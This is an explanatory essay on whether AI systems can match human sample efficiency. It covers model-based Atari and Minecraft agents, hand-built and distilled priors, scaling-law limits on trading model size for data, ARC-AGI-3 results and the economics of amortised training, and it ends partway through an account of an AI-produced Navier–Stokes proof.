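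In 2015 DeepMind's DQN program learned to play Atari video games by trial and error, using 200 million frames per game, or 38.5 days of continuous play (Fan, 2021, *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*). *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) introduced EfficientZero, which reached a similar level after two hours of play per game, a five-hundredth of the data. A year earlier, Cotra had doubted that anyone would write a learning algorithm by hand that came close to human sample efficiency.

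Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *EfficientZero V2*, describe an improved version. It works like this:

1. One neural network compresses the picture on the screen into a short list of numbers, the state.
2. Another network takes a state and a possible action and predicts the next state and the reward. Real play shows whether the predictions were right, so this network gradually becomes a simulator of the game.
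3. Two more networks suggest promising actions and estimate how much reward is still to come.
4. Before each move, the program picks up to eight actions and tries them out in the simulator. It has 16 simulations to spend and gives more of them to the actions that look best. Then it makes the chosen move in the real game.
5. The networks that suggest actions and estimate rewards train on the results of this search, so they learn to give good answers without searching.
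6. The program keeps returning to stored moments of play and searches ahead from them again with its latest networks.

Returning to old moments helps because the program was a much worse player when it recorded them. What it did next back then is a poor guide to how much a position is worth now. So the program estimates the value of a stored state s₀ by averaging over its simulations, each of which gives

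r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_{H−1} + γᴴv(s_H)

The r terms are the rewards the simulator predicts over the next H steps, and v(s_H) is the estimated reward after that. The constant γ is 0.997, so later rewards count slightly less. When Wang and colleagues instead used an older method that relies on the rewards from the stored play, the program's score on the game Asterix fell from about 62,000 to 26,000.

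They tested the program on 26 Atari games with 100,000 decisions in each, about two hours of play. To compare games with different scoring systems, researchers use

(program's score − random score) / (person's score − random score)

A result of 1 means that the program matched the person. EfficientZero V2 had a mean of 2.43 and a median of 1.29. The median is the better guide, because Breakout, Demon Attack and Asterix account for more than half of the mean. These are some of the scores:

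| Game | Random play | Person | EfficientZero V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 400.1 |
| Asterix | 210 | 8,503 | 61,810 |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 20.8 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 6,952 | 2,251 |
| Seaquest | 68 | 42,055 | 1,974 |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 100 |
| Freeway | 0 | 29.6 | 0 |

The program beat the person in 15 of the 26 games. The person still did better in Alien, Amidar, Battle Zone, Chopper Command, Freeway, Frostbite, Hero, Kangaroo, Ms. Pac-Man, Private Eye and Seaquest.

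The human scores are fixed figures for a professional player, according to *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026). *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) adds that the player could practise only as much as the programs do. Fan objects that these figures understate what people can achieve and prefers world records. That is a fair objection to calling the programs superhuman, but record holders have usually practised for far more than two hours, so their scores are little help in measuring how fast people learn. With two hours of practice each, the program outscored the professional in 15 games, even though it started from random settings and the professional had a lifetime of experience with objects and movement.

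In some of the games that people won, rewards are hard to find by chance. In Private Eye, a program that starts with random moves rarely earns points, so it has little to learn from, whereas a person can guess what might be worth trying. DeepMind's Agent57 did beat the human scores in all 57 standard Atari games, partly because it got extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. But it used 100 billion frames, which Fan converts to 52.7 years of play.

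Researchers also have little evidence yet that learning one game helps these programs learn another. *Mixture-of-World Models* trained a single model on all 26 games and reached 110% of the human score on average, while an existing method reached 114% in the same tests.

### Learning Minecraft from recordings

Minecraft is a harder test, because each game takes place in a new world and a player must make a series of tools before mining a diamond. A program named Dreamer learned to do this from scratch within 100 million steps of play, according to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023). Like EfficientZero, it learned a simulator and practised inside it.

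Its successor, Dreamer 4, learned without playing the real game (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*). The researchers gave it 2,541 hours of recordings of paid players, including their mouse movements and key presses. Dreamer 4 first learned to predict the next frames from the earlier frames and the player's actions. It then learned to imitate the players and to recognise when they had completed one of 20 tasks, such as making a particular tool. Finally, it practised those tasks inside its own simulator and learned from the rewards it predicted there.

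Hafner and colleagues then tested it in 1,000 games of an hour each. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%. OpenAI's earlier VPT program, which learned from about 100 times as many hours of video, seldom got further than making sticks.

People are still much better at finding diamonds in Minecraft. An experienced player finds one in about 20 minutes on average, while Dreamer 4 found one in about seven of every thousand games. Its training recordings add up to about 160 days of waking life and show people who already knew how to play.

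The researchers trained Dreamer 4 again on all the video but gave it the players' actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours. This version got 85% of the benefit of having all the actions on one measure of how accurately it predicted their effects, and 100% on another. The researchers also withheld every action from two of the game's three regions, which have different scenery and objects, and Dreamer 4 still got about three-quarters or more of the benefit there. These are the most important results for the weak form. If they carry over to the real world, a machine might learn most of what it needs from ordinary video, which is plentiful, and need only a little experience of acting for itself.

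A learned simulator's accuracy is still limited by the data it was trained on. Waymo and Tesla train driving software in simulators trained on recorded drives, yet they still use far more real driving than any teenager does. Developers of language models have made little use of the method, partly because a model learning to program can run its code on a real computer, which gives the exact result and often takes less computation than predicting it.

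### Whether imagined experience counts as data

EfficientZero V2 plays for two hours but trains on far more imagined play. Its settings imply that each step of real play appears in about 256 training updates, and that the program searches ahead again with 16 simulations each time, which makes roughly 4,000 imagined steps for every real one. At the speed of the real game, those imagined steps would take about ten months.

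Byrnes thinks this should change how people interpret the results, and gives AlphaZero as an example. Byrnes says AlphaZero trained on 40 million games against itself, far more than the 40,000 that Cannell gives for reaching champion level at Go. If someone showed that AlphaZero needed only 100 of those games to learn the rules and could have simulated the rest internally, Byrnes would find that interesting but would still consider the 40 million an important fact about how AlphaZero learns.

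Byrnes adds that people can't practise this way on top of their ordinary experience. Someone who is replaying a memory or playing chess in their head is hardly paying attention to their senses, so the imagined experience replaces real experience. Byrnes doesn't find it plausible that people get around this limit by running mental simulations unconsciously and much faster than real time.

Fan counts the real frames used to train a simulator, and the two hours already include those. Whether to count the imagined steps too depends on what the number is for. The weak form is about how much data developers must obtain, and they don't have to obtain imagined games, so two hours is the right figure. The imagined steps also matter when comparing the program with a brain or estimating its computation. If they are counted, the program learns little from each step but trains on an enormous number of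 them.

### Building in a prior

Simulators let a program practise, but they don't give it expectations about a new game. In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, Tsividis and colleagues (2021) wrote some of these expectations by hand into a program called EMPA. It assumes that a game contains objects, that simple rules determine what happens when objects touch, and that some objects are agents with their own goals. As it plays, EMPA infers which rules best explain what it has seen and uses them to plan. It learned 90 Atari-style games in minutes of play, about as efficiently as people.

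Dubey and colleagues slowed people down by making their prior knowledge harder to use. Tsividis and colleagues gave a machine similar knowledge, and it learned much faster. In Cannell's terms, this knowledge left the machine fewer candidate models to choose from.

But EMPA had a lot of help. It received a description of the objects on the screen instead of the raw picture, and the researchers had written the games in the same rule language that EMPA used for its guesses. Writing down what an accountant needs to expect would be much harder.

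McCoy and Griffiths (2025), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, gave a network a prior without writing rules into it. They started with a Bayesian model, which assigns a probability to each possible pattern before the learner sees any data, and used it to generate thousands of small artificial languages. They then used two-loop meta-learning to find starting weights from which a network could learn any of these languages quickly. The resulting network learned new artificial languages from a few examples, much as the Bayesian model did. It could also learn from ordinary English, which is too complex for such Bayesian models to handle easily, although the prior gave it only a small advantage there.

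A prior can help even if it contains no facts about the task. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained language models on moving patterns generated by cellular automata before showing them any text. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells in which each cell changes according to a rule about its neighbours. Each training example came from a different random rule, so the model had to work out the rule from the first part of the example to predict the rest. The researchers left out patterns that were too regular or too chaotic, which they judged roughly by how much a file-compression program could shrink them.

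After training on about 160 million tokens of these patterns, the models learned from ordinary text, mathematics or computer code 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as models that started from scratch. The patterns were better preparation than 1.6 billion tokens of web text. Most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers reset the model's attention layers, the parts that relate each token to earlier ones. This suggests that the models had learned a general way of inferring rules from earlier tokens.

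A speed-up of 1.4 to 1.6 times saves about a third of the training text. This saving is tiny compared with the gap in sample efficiency between children and language models, but it shows that engineers can create part of a useful prior with a few hundred million tokens, without relying on evolution or childhood experience.

### Getting more from the same documents

Developers who have run out of new text can also use a model to generate more. Some BabyLM entrants used a much larger model for this. In *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, Yang and colleagues (2025) instead trained the generator on the same documents as the model that would train on its output.

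One method starts by finding pairs of documents on similar subjects and training a model to write one document of each pair after reading the other. To do this well, the model has to identify the idea that the two documents share. The model then writes new documents based on the whole collection, and these are mixed into the training data. A new document might cover the same subject as an existing one from another angle or in another style.

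The researchers trained models with 3 billion and 6 billion parameters on up to a trillion tokens, and compared them with models trained repeatedly on the original documents. The synthetic documents gave up to about 60% of the improvement in question-answering scores that came from having 20 times as many different real documents. This doesn't mean they were worth 12 times as much data, because each extra document usually helps less than the one before. The method also used a separate model to find similar documents, so it didn't rely only on the original collection.

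Ordinary training leaves this information unused because it treats each document separately. A student who reads two accounts of the same battle can compare them, but a language model usually trains on them as unrelated pieces of text.

### Learning an unfamiliar game after pretraining

Pretrained models are the best test of how fast a machine can learn once it has a good prior. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 short games that Chollet and others designed to test this. Each game shows a grid of coloured squares and gives the player a few controls, but no instructions. The player must work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The games rely on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry, gravity and agents with goals. They contain no letters, numbers or familiar things such as keys and flowers, so a player can't rely on knowledge of a particular culture.

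The test compares a model's actions with people's. For each level that the model completes, the score is

(h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the model took and h is roughly the median number for people who completed the level. A model that takes twice as many actions as people scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Reasoning doesn't count as an action, so the model can think for as long as it likes between moves. The score is therefore a fairly direct measure of sample efficiency, with experience of the game as the data.

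The human standard leaves out people who got stuck. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers considered only games that at least two of them finished, so when they write that people can solve every game, they mean that some people can.

In March 2026 the leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that the most common mistake was to notice correctly what one action did but form a wrong idea of the whole game from it.

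Scores then rose quickly, partly because the models could retain more. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. An adapted setup also keeps the model's earlier reasoning and condenses the history when it gets too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that these changes tripled the score of its GPT-5.6 Sol model, which means that some of the apparent failure to learn came from losing earlier reasoning.

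In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on the adapted one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In one run on the adapted setup, it needed fewer actions than people on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions even after models could finish the games. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on the adapted one, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

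GPT-6 Astra's notes show part of how it learned. It recorded the positions of objects, the rules it had inferred and the steps it planned to take, in a compact shorthand that it invented as it played. In effect, it built a symbolic simulator of each game from far less play than EfficientZero V2 needs.

Practice on similar games may explain some of this success. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 believe this happened with their earlier puzzles, because Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' number code for colours without being told it. They now keep most of their games private and make them unlike the public ones, but a developer could still train a model on large numbers of synthetic games in the same format. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, which most jobs lack. ARC Prize doesn't regard the result as proof of AGI.

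Kokotajlo's improved version of the data argument relies on the fact that researchers failed for decades to build a system that learns on the job as efficiently as people do. Such a system now exists for short, self-contained games. The weak form of the argument still holds because, before their first game, these models were trained on far more text than any child reads.

### Learning a profession after pretraining

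Patel's case against today's models is based on professional skills, which take longer to learn than a game and for which models still need examples from hundreds of experts. Models need more tasks than a student does, and more practice on each. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel writes that a model attempts every practice task hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student might do a textbook problem once or twice.

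Patel estimates that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours. Developers have collected millions of hours of demonstrations from people operating robots this way, but their robots still can't do complex, open-ended work.

Patel suspects that models have improved mainly because developers keep adding better data, and that sample efficiency in training has changed little. As evidence, Patel cites an estimate by Epoch AI that open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. A rival can collect a leading model's answers and train on them, but can't see how that model was trained. Patel argues that rivals would find it harder to catch up if most of the progress came from secret methods. This evidence is indirect, since rivals can also discover good methods themselves or read about them in published research.

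Astra's results are consistent with Patel's examples, because the two kinds of learning differ in what the model has to remember. In an ARC-AGI-3 game, the model can hold everything it has learned in its notes and recent reasoning, and it can forget all of it when the game ends. A lawyer has to remember thousands of details for years and know what a client wants without being told. Mowshowitz finds that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often struggles to work out what the user wanted. Developers currently teach models such things mostly by further training, which requires a lot of data.

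### What the savings cost in computation

Most of these methods save data by doing more computation on each example. EfficientZero V2 searches ahead thousands of times for each real step. Its total computation can still be small because its networks are small. On a simulated walking task, 100,000 training steps took 2.7 hours on a server with eight graphics cards. Dreamer 4 is much larger, with 2 billion parameters, and its developers trained their models on 256 to 1,024 specialised chips. Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining requires developers to compare all the documents, train a second model and have it write the new text. EMPA searches through possible rules and plans while it plays.

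Lee and colleagues' method saves both data and computation. The patterns take little time to generate and train on, and the model then learns faster from text. McCoy and Griffiths's method needs a lot of computation to find the starting weights, but developers only have to find them once and can then reuse them.

The adapted setup for ARC-AGI-3 also saved computation, with GPT-6 Astra using 49% fewer tokens on games it solved in both setups because it didn't have to work things out again. Even so, the 99.9% run cost nearly $19,000 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 a game before bonuses. Systems with much less computing power do far worse, although they also use weaker models. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports a score of 16.53 out of 100 on hidden games for a system limited to one graphics chip and nine hours.

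Engineers can therefore go below the weak form's minimum on some tasks without finding a learning method as efficient as the brain's. If they build AGI the same way, it might need less data than a child receives but more computation than a child's brain performs.

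## Whether larger models can make up for missing data

The standard scaling law implies that building bigger models would, by itself, close only a small part of the gap in sample efficiency between AI and children. Larger networks do learn more from each example, and the brain has far more adjustable connections than any AI model, so size may explain some of children's advantage. Some newer training methods that the law doesn't cover also help, but so far not nearly enough to close the gap.

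### Why evolution would favour size over data

By Patel's figures, the brain is about 20 times the size of a leading model. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* estimates a ratio of 15, based on about 150 trillion synapses in the brain and a rumoured 10 trillion parameters in Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Both comparisons count each synapse as one parameter, which is only a rough guide. The brain may be larger than its synapse count suggests, because a study cited in the essay needed an artificial network of five to eight layers to imitate a detailed simulation of a single brain cell. But much of that detail may not be needed for the brain's computation. Similarly, engineers can describe a transistor with a 22-parameter model, although a computer only needs the transistor to be on or off.

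The trade-off between size and data is different for AI developers than for evolution. Training computation is proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, so doubling either one doubles a developer's bill. Doubling the size of an animal's brain means it needs more food, but doubling the length of its childhood also doubles the time in which it could die before reproducing. According to the essay, selection should therefore have produced a very large network that learns from little data.

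The numbers seem to support this. For a fixed amount of computation, language models do best with about one parameter for every 20 tokens of training data. A person with 100 trillion synapses who takes in 200 million words has 500,000 synapses for every word.

The contrast shrinks to a factor of five if we count what the eyes send to the brain. The essay estimates this at 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits by the age of 12, or 16 bits per synapse. A language model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, at 4 bits of information per token, gets 80 bits per parameter. The essay uses the visual estimate to argue that children receive plenty of data. If that is right, it weakens the essay's other argument, based on the word count, that children receive very little.

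### The limit that a scaling law sets

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) described a language model's error with the formula

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

This is the usual scaling law for data with an added term, A/N^a, for the error from having too small a model. N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the error that no model can avoid. Patel uses this law in *The data black hole at the center of AI* to argue that size can't explain the human advantage. The argument takes four steps:

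1. Start with a compute-optimal model, meaning one with the lowest error for its training computation. Making it 1% larger would mean training it on about 1% less data. At the optimum, the gain from the first change exactly offsets the loss from the second, so a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b.
2. The size term is therefore b/a times the data term, and the avoidable error adds up to (1 + b/a) × B/D^b.
3. Now let N grow without limit, so that the size term vanishes. The model can reach the same error with a smaller amount of data, D′, for which B/D′^b = (1 + b/a) × B/D^b.
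4. Rearranging gives the largest possible saving: D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b).

Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, a = 0.3392 and b = 0.2849, give a saving of 8.5 times, which Patel rounds to 10. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. They recovered 240 of the training runs from a published graph and refitted the formula, which gave constants of 0.3478 and 0.3658 and a saving of 7.1 times.

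So an infinitely large model trained on about 5 trillion tokens could match a compute-optimal one trained on 40 trillion. Even 5 trillion is more than 20,000 times the 200 million words a person takes in. A model the size of a brain would save less data. The same formula implies that a compute-optimal model made 15 or 20 times larger would need about a quarter of the data to match its original performance.

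A model that is small relative to its training data has more to gain from being larger. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B trained on 4,500 tokens per parameter, so nearly all of its avoidable error comes from its size. With the refitted constants, an infinitely large model would match it after about 100 billion tokens instead of 36 trillion, which is 350 times fewer. Even 100 billion tokens is 500 times what a person takes in. The leading models probably have less to gain, because Patel's figures for their size and data are consistent with about 20 tokens per parameter.

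### How far the formula reaches

Hoffmann and colleagues' models had between 70 million and about 16 billion parameters and trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. A learner with 100 trillion parameters and 200 million tokens would be thousands of times larger than the largest of these models and have a twenty-fifth of the data used to train any of them on the fewest tokens. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the formula fitted badly for the five runs with the fewest tokens per parameter, and left them out. Some of the models from those runs had errors up to 70% higher than others trained with similar computation. If anything, large models with little data did worse than the formula predicts.

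The additive formula also treats size and data as independent. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, compared it with hundreds of training runs and found that it was least accurate when one was large and the other small. Raising the sum of the two terms to a power k fits better:

L = E + (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k

On the largest models in their own set of runs, this cut the average error of the predictions from 5.2% to 0.7%. But it doesn't support the argument that larger models can make up for the missing data. Two models still have the same error whenever the sums inside their brackets are equal, so the formula for the largest possible saving in data doesn't change. With Videau and colleagues' constants, that saving is roughly 3 to 9 times.

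A stronger objection is that both formulas describe models trained by standard methods, using each piece of text once. Developers with plenty of computation but little text would train their models differently.

### Making more of a fixed amount of text

The simplest change is to repeat the text. Up to about four passes, repetition helps almost as much as the same amount of new text. With more passes, the model increasingly memorises its training text, and its predictions on unfamiliar text get worse.

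Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, studied how good a model developers could train with unlimited computation but only 200 million tokens, which is also Patel's count for a person. With standard training, extra passes over the data and extra parameters eventually made the models worse, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Much stronger weight decay fixed this. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step, which discourages memorising. The best setting for the larger models was about 30 times the usual one, and with it the error fell steadily as the models grew.

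Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models helped even more. Three models with 300 million parameters each did better than the error Kim and colleagues projected for a single infinitely large one. They measured the gains by how much more data standard training would need to reach the same error:

| Method, with 200 million tokens | Equivalent increase in data |
|---|---|
| One model with 1.4 billion parameters and strong weight decay | 2.09 times |
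| The same method, projected to infinite size | 2.29 times |
| Five such models averaged, with settings chosen for averaging | 3.75 times |
| Infinitely many models of infinite size, projected | 5.17 times |

The best models that Kim and colleagues actually trained learned as much from the amount of text a person encounters as standard training does from about 750 million tokens. They found similar gains in data efficiency with up to 1.6 billion tokens. They also averaged the outputs of eight models to generate training text for one small model, which kept 83% of the benefit, so developers can run the small model instead of all eight.

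The savings were larger when the model had already learned a lot. Kim and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 3B, a small pretrained model from Meta, further training on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Eight copies trained this way and combined by averaging scored 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while a single copy trained on the full 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%. Some of the improvement came from better training settings, since the single copy used the original ones. But the result fits the view that a model with a good prior needs less later data.

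*q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) reported higher figures with 100 million tokens, about what a child hears by 13. Eight separately trained models with 1.8 billion parameters each, averaged together, were worth about ten times the data. To produce a group of models more efficiently, the researchers then repeatedly raised and lowered the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the parameters, and saved a copy at the end of every cycle. Each new copy trained partly on the previous copy's predictions. With 480 copies from five training runs, this method was worth 12.9 times the data.

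Adding more models can't continue to help at that rate. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, analysed a simplified case in which the error of K averaged models is

shared error + (one model's error − shared error) / K

Averaging the predictions of several models cancels only the mistakes that differ from model to model. Mistakes that all of them make because they learned from the same limited data remain, no matter how many models are averaged.

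Other methods give smaller gains. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) hid random parts of the text during training and estimated that this was equivalent to having 1.3 times as much data.

Even if the 12.9-fold saving multiplied the scaling law's 8.5-fold saving, a model that now needs 40 trillion tokens would still need about 360 billion, or 1,800 times as many as a person encounters. The two savings probably overlap, because Mandal and colleagues' models were already very large for the amount of data they were trained on.

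Training time is also an obstacle. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, found that repetition stays useful for longer if the model updates its parameters after smaller batches of text. This and a few other changes raised the best number of passes for a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 8 to 32. But smaller batches require more updates, which must be done one after another. Min extended the trend to a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text, which would need about 214 passes and take 22.6 years to train on 6,144 chips. This projection goes far beyond the models Min tested and is offered only as an illustration. Larger batches or more chips per update would shorten the run, but larger batches eventually lead to worse predictions, and adding chips speeds up each update only up to a point.

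### Gwern's proposal for very large networks

All these experiments used networks far smaller than a brain, even relative to their data. Kim and colleagues' largest single model had seven parameters per token, while a person has 500,000 synapses per word. The results might differ at a ratio closer to the human one.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern (2024), in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, suggests training an extremely large network on a small, varied and carefully filtered set of data, using very high learning rates. The resulting large steps would keep the network from settling into a solution that merely memorises its examples, and would eventually "catapult" it into one that generalises as people do. The proposal draws on grokking, in which a small network first memorises its training examples and only much later, quite suddenly, begins to get unfamiliar ones right.

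If Gwern is right, current scaling laws could fail to capture the effect. The network would perform poorly until near the end of training, so a developer who judged the method by its early results would abandon it. The network would also retain little of its training data, much as adults remember little of early childhood. Gwern proposes training models with several trillion parameters for relatively few steps, then testing them on arithmetic and on pictures altered to fool ordinary networks.

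Kim and colleagues' results offer slight support, since very large networks needed far stronger restraints on memorising than developers normally use. But the networks' error fell smoothly as they grew, with no sudden jump. Gwern rates the proposal "unlikely" to be right but gives it the highest score for importance.

Byrnes thinks that treating the brain as a language model with 100 trillion parameters is coherent but wrong, because the brain keeps learning throughout life and the small circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a language model. If the brain uses a different algorithm, a law fitted to language models is little help in estimating what the brain's size contributes.

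### Learning to drive

Driving is a popular example of the human advantage. A teenager learns in 20 to 30 hours of practice. When the essay on dissolving the gap appeared, Waymo's cars had driven about 200 million miles without a driver, and Tesla's customers had covered 10 billion miles with its software driving under their supervision. At an assumed 30 miles an hour, the comparison looks like this:

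| | Hours on the road | Compared with 30 hours of practice | Compared with 16 years of waking life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 6.7 million | 220,000 times | 70 times |
| Tesla | 330 million | 11 million times | 3,600 times |

Patel argues that even with those 16 years included, the teenager has used at least a thousand to ten thousand times less data than the companies needed. Tesla's mileage fits that range and Waymo's doesn't, although Waymo also trains its software on billions of simulated miles. Neither total measures how much data the companies needed, because many of Waymo's miles come from carrying passengers, and another hour on an empty road teaches the software very little.

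The companies also have to meet a higher standard than a learner does. A teenager who has just passed the test is a much worse driver than average. The companies use some of the extra data to handle rare dangers that most learners never encounter in 30 hours.

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that size is probably a major cause of what remains. The network that steers the car has to fit in the car. Tesla's onboard computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion parameters at half a byte each, or less than a four-thousandth of the brain's synapses. If driving follows a scaling law like the one for language, unlimited data would still leave the error at

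E + A/N^a

Beyond some point, more miles would help little, and the company would need a bigger computer. The brain is in the opposite position. As with Qwen3-8B, a larger network could save the company a great deal of data, but the essay gives no measurements to show that driving follows such a law.

Byrnes argues that size is not enough, because no known algorithm could learn to drive as a teenager does, from 18 years of varied experience followed by 30 hours in a car. If one could, Byrnes argues, somebody would already have used it, because that would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did. Byrnes also rejects the replies that the resulting network would be too big to run in a car and that training it would take too much computing power. The first reply is a weak explanation for the lack of a demonstration, since researchers could test a network of any size in a driving simulator.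 The second is stronger, because a company might not spend the money for 18 years' worth of varied training on an unproven method.

The essay's author thinks the missing ideas are mainly about how to build a model of the world that carries over to new tasks, but still gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, the program that learned Atari games in two hours, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. The larger version would need more than a thousand times the memory of Tesla's onboard computer. Two years of non-stop driving is about 17,500 hours, which is nearly 600 times as long as a teenager practices driving, but less than a fifth of the time the teenager has spent awake.

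## Whether AGI needs to learn as efficiently as people

A program that needed two years of driving to match a teenager with 30 hours of practice would be an inefficient learner, but a company could still copy it into every car it sold. How much the gap in sample efficiency matters for AGI depends on whether programs can also learn other kinds of work once and then be copied.

### Needing a childhood's data and learning like a child

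The weak form is that developers will need at least a childhood's worth of data to build the first AGI. People often confuse this with the claim that an AGI must learn as efficiently as a child. If a model became an AGI after training on 200,000 times as many words as a person takes in, the weak form would still be true when data is counted in words, but the efficiency claim would be false.

Evolution's long search may show that human learning is hard to beat, but Kokotajlo's test also requires evidence that AGI needs to learn as efficiently as people. To find out whether it does, we have to look at the work an AGI would do.

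A system can also need a lot of data in training and then learn new tasks from little, as Cotra's imagined game-player would. An employer would care only about how fast the system learns on the job, so the argument that AGI must learn as efficiently as people is strongest when applied to the finished system.

### Work that keeps changing

In *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, Bouchard (2025) argues that general intelligence means learning quickly from little data, and that a large stock of slowly learned skills is no substitute. She puts the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at well under 1 in 1,000.

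Her main example is AlphaStar, which she says played the equivalent of 60,000 years of StarCraft against itself to reach the game's top league. She compares it with an imaginary professional who has played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35, or about 23 years in total. Even this person would have learned more than 2,500 times as fast. On a lower count of 13,300 years of self-play, the ratio would still be nearly 600.

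Bouchard focuses more on AlphaStar's later matches. It did not learn between them, and its win rate levelled off within the top league, which has only about 200 players in each region. Some leading players suspect that they met it often enough to find its weaknesses. The evidence is anecdotal, but it illustrates her point that the machine has the advantage in a short match but would lose it to a person over a hundred matches in a month. She argues that most occupations also change, so a slow learner's skills go out of date.

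Some work also leaves few examples to learn from. Therapists rarely record their sessions, for privacy reasons, and business negotiations are confidential. An AI system can't easily learn by practicing instead, because a company can't negotiate the same merger a thousand times to find out which approach works. The company could simulate the other side, but then the system would learn the simulation's mistakes.

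Bouchard doesn't expect more computing power to make up for slow learning. She cites the philosopher Toby Ord's calculation about reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success. Repeating the scale-up that developers had already made would, by his calculation, take five times the electricity the world generates in a year, for a modest gain. But that figure is for an unchanged training method, and models improved a great deal in 2026 without any such increase.

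Part of her case depends on how "general intelligence" is defined. If it means learning fast, an AGI has to learn fast, but this doesn't tell us what a slow learner could do. If AGI is defined by the work it can do, whether it must learn fast depends on how much of that work involves learning something new from a few cases. AlphaStar is also old evidence of how quickly machines adapt. The best models now need fewer moves than people to master the short games of ARC-AGI-3, although those games have no opponents who study the model's habits for a month.

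### One training run and billions of uses

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel accepts that models learn less efficiently than people but argues that inefficient training can still be profitable. Nobody would pay to train a person who had to read every public program on GitHub, a website where developers share code, before becoming a competent programmer. That person would die before finishing and, even if they could finish, could work on only one project at a time. A model can read the programs in parallel, and its developer can spread the training cost over billions of sessions.

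The arithmetic is simple. If training for a skill costs F, the developer uses the skill n times, and each use costs c to run, then

cost per use = F/n + c

Suppose it costs $100 million to train a model to prepare a common kind of tax return, and the model prepares a billion of them. Training adds 10 cents to the cost of each return. For an accountant who costs $50,000 to train and prepares 5,000 returns in a career, training adds $10 per return. The model's training costs 2,000 times as much in total but a hundredth as much per return. If only a thousand people ever filed a certain kind of return, spending the same $100 million to train a model for it would add $100,000 to the cost of each one.

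Copies of a model can also pool their experience, which partly answers Bouchard's worry about change. Suppose a new tax rule lasts for a year and each firm sees 20 relevant cases a month. An accountant who needs five cases would learn the rule in about a week. A system that needs 5,000 would see only 240 at one firm before the rule expired. If 100 firms shared their cases, it would have enough in two and a half months.

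Pooling data fails for Bouchard's most convincing examples. Therapists and negotiators can't freely share their records, and what a lawyer learns about one client may be useless for the next. Spreading the cost of data doesn't help if the data doesn't exist.

Patel recognises these limits. Some jobs, such as a bank teller's, were predictable enough to automate long before modern AI, while others regularly involve problems unlike anything in the training data. Patel puts software engineering in the second group and would bet on more demand for human software engineers in 2028 than in 2026. In November, Patel (2026) still held in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that models are less productive because they lack some learning abilities, and rejected the idea that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work.

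Patel and Bouchard agree about how inefficiently machines learn, but they disagree about how capable such a learner can become. Two results from 2026 are directly relevant to the second question.

### A famous problem solved in 88 hours

In September 2026, OpenAI's agents proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, allow speeds to become infinite in a finite time under a smooth outside force. Whether smooth fluid motion can break down had been an open question for roughly 90 years, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that the company used 10,000 autonomous agents running on an unreleased model, and that the proof passed a formal check in the programming language Lean. The agents took 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI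 claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). If all of them worked throughout, that is 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of non-stop work.

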